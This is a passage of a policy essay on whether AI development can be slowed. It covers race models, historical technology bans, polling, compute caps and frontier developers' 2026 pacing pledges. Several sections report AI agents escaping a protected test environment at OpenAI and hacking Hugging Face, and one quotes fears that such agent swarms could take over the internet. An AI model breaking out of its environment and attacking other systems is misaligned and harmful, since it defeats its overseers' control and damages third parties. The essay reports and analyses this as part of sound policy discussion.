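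Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new models until release. In the middle range, a company can then break an agreement and build up a lead before its rival notices. If the delay is long enough, cooperation fails even though both companies would have preferred it. Openness therefore helps companies that are trying to cooperate. It can make things worse for companies that aren't, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the teams had no agreement to check and knowing more about rivals made the race more dangerous.

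Repeated interaction does not always lead rivals to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other's economies and AI programmes. If they play only once, they sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating the game, adding powerful new weapons and allowing a pre-emptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds existential risks that accumulate over time.

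*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a simpler race. Two players who are always safe have an expected payoff of 59 each. A player who is always unsafe against a safe one expects 121.6 if no disaster happens, and nothing if one does. Mutual safety is therefore stable only if the risk of disaster is at least 51.5 per cent, while mutual recklessness remains stable until the risk reaches 92.1 per cent. The thresholds are this high because the reckless player loses only its winnings in a disaster. In the experiment, players were less safe when they fell behind, much like the weaker state in Roussel and colleagues' model.

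### More players, different beliefs and rivalry at home

Most of these models have only two players, but at least five companies are at the frontier. If a single racer is enough to ruin an agreement, each company must trust all the others. If a company is 90 per cent confident in each rival, and the rivals decide independently, the chance that they all keep the agreement is 66 per cent with four rivals and 39 per cent with nine. In the trust game at the start of this section, where a developer needs more than 50 per cent confidence to pause, the company would pause with four rivals and race with nine.

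*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing the industry's resources among more companies makes development faster and more dangerous. Above a certain market size, companies race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. This can be rational because a company that stays out would still suffer if a rival caused a disaster.

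Players may also disagree about the risk. Suppose two equally capable states both think losing control would be 20 times as bad as winning would be good. One thinks racing carries a 15 per cent risk, and the other thinks it carries a 1 per cent risk but gives the same speed advantage. By the thresholds above, the cautious state pauses whatever its rival does, since 20 is more than 8.9. The optimistic state races whatever its rival does, since 20 is less than 38. It then has an 82 per cent chance of winning, so the less worried state will probably build the first superintelligence. Better inspections wouldn't stop it, because it would race even if it were certain that the other had paused. It would pause only if it changed its mind about the risk.

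Finally, a country's leaders make its decisions, and their interests can differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years and may favour policies that bring benefits sooner than a pause would. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a danger to the state, but a leader who expected to hold that power might see it as a reason to build.

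Companies are also likely to give disaster less weight than governments do. If a company's owners consider only their investment, they lose no more in a disaster that kills everyone than in a bankruptcy. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, if losing the race would also bankrupt the company, C is about 0, well below the 1.6 at which it would match a rival's pause, so it would race even if its rivals had stopped. The people who run the company may care much more about disaster than its owners do, but a board can replace them.

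Competition between companies may be a prisoner's dilemma even when competition between their governments is a trust game. A government can solve the dilemma among companies in its own country by ordering them all to stop and punishing any that don't. Two rival governments have no authority above them, so each must decide whether to trust the other before it restrains its own companies.

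## Have societies refused powerful technologies before?

Societies may have refused several valuable technologies that they could have built. Even one such refusal would disprove the claim that humanity builds everything that is both valuable and possible, which leads some people to think superhuman AI is inevitable. If that claim were true, a government that ordered its companies to stop building superhuman AI would affect only who builds it and when.

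*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace adds that valuable inventions are often delayed even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop a drug from it until 1939.

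The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases where somebody could have captured substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others. These cases can disprove the rule that people never resist such technologies, but they can't show how often restraint succeeds, because the project leaves out the technologies that nobody resisted. They are more useful for finding out what makes restraint work. In each case, it matters how much a builder would gain, who could build the technology alone, whether others would notice, and what held people back.

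### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. European governments began signing a ban on cloning people in January 1998, Britain made it a crime in 2001, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. A company called Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, but thirty years after Dolly nobody has shown that a cloned human exists.

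The incentive to clone humans was small. Few people want a genetic copy of themselves, and a government that cloned its best physicist would have to wait 25 years for the result. A single clinic could try it and might keep the pregnancy secret, so fear of detection can't fully explain why doctors held back. Medical ethics and the law also deterred them, because they would risk their careers. So did the failure rate, since Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

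Grace is more impressed by the restraint over human genetic modification. Countries have barely pursued it, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement against it. But one scientist was enough to break this norm. In 2018, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

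### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The United States gave up fairly little, because it had nuclear weapons and because germs are slow, hard to aim and dangerous to the attacker's own troops.

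The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* cites the programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical.

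Any country with a pharmaceutical industry could have cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention on its own, because the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons and the treaty has no inspectors. Ken Alibek, deputy director of the Soviet program Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. In a trust game, where each country prefers to hold back as long as the others do, that belief is enough to make a country build. Revulsion at the weapons and their limited military value did more than the treaty to restrain the countries that held back.

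### The spread of nuclear weapons

In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, although dozens of industrial countries could probably build a bomb without help. The incentive to build nuclear weapons is much larger than for biological weapons, because even a poor country with a few warheads is hard to invade.

Cheating on nuclear agreements is usually fairly visible. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, international inspectors check that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium for weapons. But Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

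Alongside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments used incentives, promises and force to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as its security improved and apartheid neared its end.

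The United States built the first atomic bomb during a war, partly for fear that Germany would build one, and four other countries had tested their own before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested theirs since. The nuclear case suggests that governments can limit how many countries follow the first builder, but it gives little hope that they can stop the first one.

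### Nuclear power

Local opponents stopped a planned reactor at Bodega Bay in California in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011, after the Fukushima disaster, Germany decided to close its reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that this kind of resistance costs $1 billion to $10 billion a year and causes 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year.

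Nobody can build a nuclear reactor secretly, and a company needs permission to build one, so regulators can stop a project or make it unprofitable. AI Impacts reports that American safety rules have made construction ten times as expensive. It also notes that regulators take the blame when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, which gives them a strong reason to be cautious.

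Restrictions also slowed improvements in the technology itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same percentage. If the reduction were 20 per cent, for instance, the cost would fall to 64 per cent of its original level after two doublings and to 33 per cent after five. With fewer new plants, the industry learned less about building them cheaply, so plants stayed expensive and companies ordered fewer of them.

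This restraint was only partial, since France built dozens of reactors while Italy closed its own. Refusing nuclear power also cost electricity companies little, because they could burn gas or coal instead, and most of the benefit of cleaner air would have gone to other people. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who would have gained from the technologies the main reason to doubt that its cases show people strongly resisting temptation.

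### Does AI pay more, and is it easier to hide?

Superhuman AI probably offers its builder much more than cloning or nuclear power did. AI Impacts noted that the value at stake in its cases exceeded the roughly $100 billion a year then going into AI, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta now expect to spend over $700 billion on capital projects this year. AI developers also charge their customers directly, so they can capture more of the value than a reactor's owner can.

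In reply to the argument from incentives, Grace argues that a machine that would probably kill its maker is worthless to the maker, however much people would pay for a safe one, so nobody needs a treaty to stop people from making it. But only people who believe the danger is that high have this reason to hold back.

Only about five companies and a few governments could now pursue superhuman AI on their own. That is far fewer than could have made biological weapons, though the number will grow as costs fall. Their data centres are as easy to spot as nuclear reactors, but the work inside is hard to see. Biology presents a similar problem, because equipment that can make weapons also has peaceful uses.

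A taboo among scientists would also be harder to establish now, because AI already employs many people who have staked their careers on it. AI Impacts describes how climate scientists and campaigners discouraged research on artificially cooling the planet, even though such cooling might be worth trillions of dollars a year. That field was tiny, and its taboo was fragile. After the editor of a major journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

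A ban on superhuman AI may also have to meet a stricter standard. Opponents of nuclear waste can count halving the number of reactors a country builds as progress, and nine nuclear-armed states are better than 25. But if a single superhuman system could cause a global disaster, a ban that stopped all developers but one would fail. None of the four cases is a precedent for restraint that is both this complete and requires the people restrained to give up this much.

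### Attempts to stop superhuman AI

Campaigners are nevertheless trying to get superintelligence banned. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates. More than 70,000 people have signed the statement. It has no legal force, but it shows that opposition to superintelligence crosses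 party lines.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with a bill that would make a ban American law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would therefore ban human-level AI too. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

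Several employees of leading developers endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It has not become law. Democrats won back Congress in November, which makes some regulation more likely, but President Trump could still veto a ban. He opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

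On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Congress had not ordered such a halt. The groups argue that the companies are breaking the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers.

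The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The plaintiffs are using the incident much as opponents of nuclear power used Chernobyl. They also quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Even a complete victory would bind only the five defendants, but it would stop all the American companies at the frontier at once and leave the developers behind them with nobody to copy.

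### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In the AP-NORC poll reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 per cent answered "too quickly" and 2 per cent "too slowly".

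Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four views of what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six per cent also supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

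Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters that defined it as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, more than two-thirds of likely voters backed the proposal by Sanders and Casar. The proposal combined a ban with a temporary pause, so some may have cared only about the pause.

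Polls don't show what people would give up to get what they want, but the AP-NORC poll comes closest because it asked how important several goals were. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so about competing with China. Competition with China, Trump's main reason for not slowing down, seems to matter less to the public than the danger does. But many people doubt that opposition will work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, yet a majority expected somebody to build superhuman AI anyway.

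### How could anyone check a limit on training?

A ban on superintelligence needs a limit that inspectors can measure, and the usual proposal is a cap on the compute used to train a model. That compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, 100,000 such chips would reach it in about 290 days, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 79 years.

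*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes that governments require developers to measure and report their compute, and cap the amount used both to train models and to run them. Chipmakers could build part of the enforcement into the chips, much as phone makers build in security features. A chip might, for example, be unable to join a large cluster without a valid licence. Aguirre, who campaigns for a ban, considers this feasible because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Inspectors could trace chips from the factory to the data centre and compare what a site could have computed with what its owner reported.

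Inspectors would have to know what a company's chips were doing, not just how many it had. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in late 2025, so it could reach the limit in this example by diverting 6 per cent of them from its customers. Inspectors could perhaps use tamper-resistant logs to check for this, but they would have to do so without learning the company's secrets. The limit would also have to fall as better methods made each operation more productive. China is developing its own chips, so American control of the supply chain may not last. These problems are serious, but inspectors looking for biological weapons would have faced worse ones, because a germ laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building.

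### What would a temporary ban achieve?

Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, and the history of arms control gives his view some support. But a ban that will almost certainly fail eventually can still cause a long delay. If a ban had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, but it would last 20 years on average. Grace thinks people tend to treat a delay that can't last forever as worthless.

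A twenty-year delay would not refute Chalmers, whose argument allows centuries for superintelligence to arrive, but it would matter a great deal to people alive now. Researchers could use the time to learn how to control the systems that already exist, and governments could set up inspections and negotiate with rivals before either side was close to winning. But people would also go twenty years without any cures that superhuman AI might have found.

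People disagree about how much safer the delay would make the world. Grace mentions the objection that safety research is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers can study similar ones. On that view, the best time to stop is the last moment, but nobody knows when that will be. Another worry is that chips would keep improving during the ban. If they became ten times as powerful, the first developer to resume could train a far more capable model in one step, with no intermediate models to learn from.

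A ban that also limited chip production would reduce this danger. A ban on selling advanced models might too, since developers depend on sales and on investors who expect sales to grow. Nuclear power suggests that restrictions on use can hold back a technology for decades, but AI Impacts is very unsure whether the same would happen with AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous progress without selling much.

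## What happened when the leading developers said they wanted to slow down?

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. They were talking about their own products, which they had the power to delay, so their next actions are the best available test of whether AI developers' fears affect what they build.

### The warnings

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that their companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

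The statement asked for a way to slow down, but nobody who signed it undertook to stop or delay any work. The reason it gives is that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Meta's AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Ilya Sutskever. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. In a trust game, where each side will pause only if it expects the others to, such knowledge is valuable even if nobody's preferences change.

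The warnings became more urgent after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. But on 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major step towards human-level AI. Three days later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The same day, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

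On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. But he thought the company was trying its best, and he did not resign.

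### What each leader promised on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones that hacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

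Amodei was careful to say that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support.
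3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that the other leaders replied within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis said the details needed work but "the direction is correct". In these replies, none of them named a limit, a date or a model that his company would hold back. Altman's one concrete announcement was that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

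The only firm new commitment about development that day was Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Evaluators would make a later agreement easier to trust, though they don't slow development by themselves.

Amodei also set a limit on how far democracies should slow down. If they lose more time than American companies' lead over Chinese ones, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". This is hard to reconcile with his hope of gaining "an extra year or two" for safety research. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, trail the frontier by about four to ten months. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, a year's delay would use up the whole lead. The gap might close more slowly, because followers learn from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead. If they don't, most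 of his plan's benefit depends on getting China to slow down too, which is the hardest step.

### How governments responded

The Trump administration had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. On 8 September, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that in the days after the essay, some members of Congress wanted to stay in session to pass a law, but neither Congress nor the president was in a hurry to act.

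On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). They agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- internal controls on what models can do, including whether they break into other systems
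- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that complies fully can still develop AI as fast as it likes, provided its controls keep up. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles,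 2026).

China's government did not join the call to slow down. Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. The draft export controls that China's commerce ministry published in October would restrict who receives Chinese AI technology, but not how fast Chinese companies develop it. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took a small step towards cooperation by starting to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis, but it doesn't require either country to develop AI more slowly.

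By early December the United States still had no federal law to pace AI. On 30 November the leading developers asked again, within hours of one another. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Hassabis endorsed an international proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans superintelligence may become, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Amodei proposed giving the government the power to block training runs and releases.

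### How a waiting period would work

Amodei made the most specific proposal, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Suppose a developer needs 180 days to build each generation with the help of the one before. If work on the next generation stopped during a 90-day wait, the interval between generations would rise to 270 days and progress would be a third slower. If AI became so good at research that each generation took only 30 days, the same wait would raise the interval to 120 days, and the developer would produce about three generations a year instead of twelve.

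The rule would therefore have its largest effect when progress was most dangerous. It would slow development by less than these invented figures suggest, since staff could keep working with the older model while they waited. A developer might also split one large advance into several unfinished models and argue that none of them was new, so the law would need to define a new model in a way that is hard to evade.

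### What the developers did

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. In October it began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

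METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was of limited value to outsiders. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason for a company that wants to slow the field, but a company protecting its trade secrets would give the same reason. METR had at least kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

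Anthropic also reported that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), a summary of the Axios coverage. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. This is the clearest case of a developer slowing itself down after the September statements. Six weeks is short compared with how far open-weight models lag behind, but it is a real concession to OpenAI and Google, which can match a new capability within about three months. Anthropic still kept releasing models during the autumn.

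OpenAI's record is more mixed. On the day of the White House accord, it launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. During Altman's speech, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other companies. OpenAI did postpone its share offering, and Altman said it would wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu notes reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Staying private may reduce quarterly pressure from shareholders, but it doesn't force a company to build more slowly if it gets the money elsewhere.

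| Developer | What its leaders said | What it did by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developers must slow down, and a law should make them | Admitted METR, reported a six-week training delay, released new models and held a record share offering |
| OpenAI | Agreed, then proposed shared limits on superintelligence | Postponed its share offering, sought private money, launched new agents and released GPT-6.2 |
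| Google DeepMind | Hassabis called the direction correct | Google signed the accord and continued to expand its data centres |
| SpaceXAI | Musk wrote that Amodei was right | Signed the accord |
| Meta | Its AI chief scientist signed the July statement | Signed the accord, continued to expand its data centres and promoted its Muse agent |

Spending plans show little sign of a slowdown. In third-quarter results published after the September statements, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. But companies order chips and sign leases long in advance, so these plans mostly reflect what they wanted before September.

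### Why they didn't slow down together

American competition law is one obstacle. It generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually harm customers. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other not to release a better model before June, customers would wait longer and each company could keep charging for its old one. A court might treat this as a cartel even if both companies were sincerely afraid of what they were building. The companies can more safely agree on how to test models, which is roughly what the accord provides for. Congress could remove the problem by imposing the limit itself or by exempting safety agreements.

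In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official, thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without an assurance that the others won't take advantage. He adds that AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's essay, which shows leaders what a serious slowdown might cost. But two months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares at a price above the range the company had first suggested, although Amodei, its chief executive, was still calling for limits. They evidently didn't expect those limits to reduce its profits much.

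An agreement among the American leaders would also leave out the companies trailing them. No Chinese developer signed the accord. The American companies could ignore competitors that were far behind for a few months, but a longer slowdown would let those competitors catch up. Each one that did would be another company the rest had to trust.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have talked most about pacing, have not settled what it means. On 8 December, Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that they were sharing data on how fast their models were improving but disagreed on how to measure it and when to slow down. The measure matters because companies make progress in different ways. If a limit applied to training compute, a developer with better methods could keep improving while its rivals waited. If it applied to test scores, a developer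 could train a much better model and keep it for internal research, where it might speed up the next model most. A limit on the share of research done by AI would address the danger more directly, but METR, even with access like an employee's, found that much of the evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

Developers also have to persuade people who doubt their motives. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) argues that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, and that this distrust is the critical barrier to oversight.

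### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Some critics think the companies wanted rules that would keep competitors out. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". A company captures a regulator when the rules serve the company instead of the public. Sacks later argued that the cost of complying with Amodei's proposals would fall hardest on small developers. A $20 million audit, for instance, would be negligible for Anthropic but would take a tenth of the budget of a company that spends $200 million a year.

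Not all the critics oppose regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should police itself. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies have often said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to push for the opposite.

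The proposal itself gives some basis for the suspicion, because if everyone slows down by the same amount, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which he presented as a reason for companies to accept it. A leading company is more likely to support a rule that does little to weaken its position, so its support is weaker evidence against the suspicion.

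Other parts of the proposal count against this suspicion. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield it from lawsuits. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei opposes both in his second essay. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed the rules. The power to block a training run would also threaten the largest developers first, since they train the most capable models.

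Defenders also point to the employees who signed the July statement. An engineer doesn't set company strategy, and a slower pace could make her job less exciting and her shares less valuable. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the fear is not just a story executives tell regulators. But employees who own shares would also benefit if regulation protected their company's lead, so the signatures don't prove disinterest. Coxon is a stronger witness on this point because he gave up his job and accused both leading companies instead of asking for a rule that would favour one of them.

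### Were the developers disinclined to build?

None of the four leaders who spoke on 12 September expressed what Chalmers calls disinclination, or not wanting to build. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Hubinger's view that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence evidently doesn't meet that condition, because the problem may still be solvable.

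Amodei also repeats Anthropic's argument that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that by leading, Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to a safety standard he considers badly inadequate.

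The leaders said they would rather go more slowly if their rivals did the same, and Anthropic accepted a short delay even though its rivals were not required to do so. This suggests that their situation is closer to a trust game than to a prisoner's dilemma, but only if they would keep an agreement when they could gain a lot by breaking it, which none of them has yet had to show.

It is too early to say that the warnings changed nothing. Models released in October or November were largely the result of decisions made before September, and a developer's decision in September to slow down might have few visible effects before 2027. Anthropic's six-week delay can't yet count as a lasting change either, because the company could make up the time later with more chips or more help from AI. The models and training runs of 2027 will be better evidence, especially if a developer holds back a finished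 system while a rival is selling one just as good.

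## Would the incentives carry development to an intelligence explosion?

The leading developers already use AI to help design, test and improve their next AI systems. I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that automated AI research like this would lead to an intelligence explosion. For that to happen, companies would have to keep paying for the research, governments would have to keep allowing it, and the research would have to speed up as the systems doing it improved. Incentives can lead companies to fund the research and governments to allow it, but it may still not speed up if new ideas are too hard to find.

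### Why developers automate their own research first

A developer that wants to sell AI to hospitals has to learn how hospitals work, satisfy regulators and win over doctors. But it can put an agent to work on its own code right away, because its engineers know what they need and have records of how people did the work before. A program can often check within minutes whether the result is good.

A developer also gains more from an agent that finds a better training method than from one that earns fees by drafting contracts. The better method improves everything the developer sells afterwards, including its next agent.

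Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would not speed up this much.

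The typical Anthropic engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and a securities filing in October put the third-quarter figure at over 45 times. Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic asked 130 research staff in March how much they produced with its best model compared with no AI, the median answer was about 4 times as much, and the company suspects that even this is too high.

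OpenAI is doing the same. The Decoder reports that its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for everything from debugging training systems to running experiments. Given a fairly vague prompt, Sol also carried out the post-training of a smaller model called Luna. (Post-training is the stage in which a developer teaches an already trained model particular skills and behaviour.)

An automated researcher is also attractive because a developer can profit from it without selling it. If the developer keeps it secret, rivals can't train their own models on its output.

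### What pulls the other way

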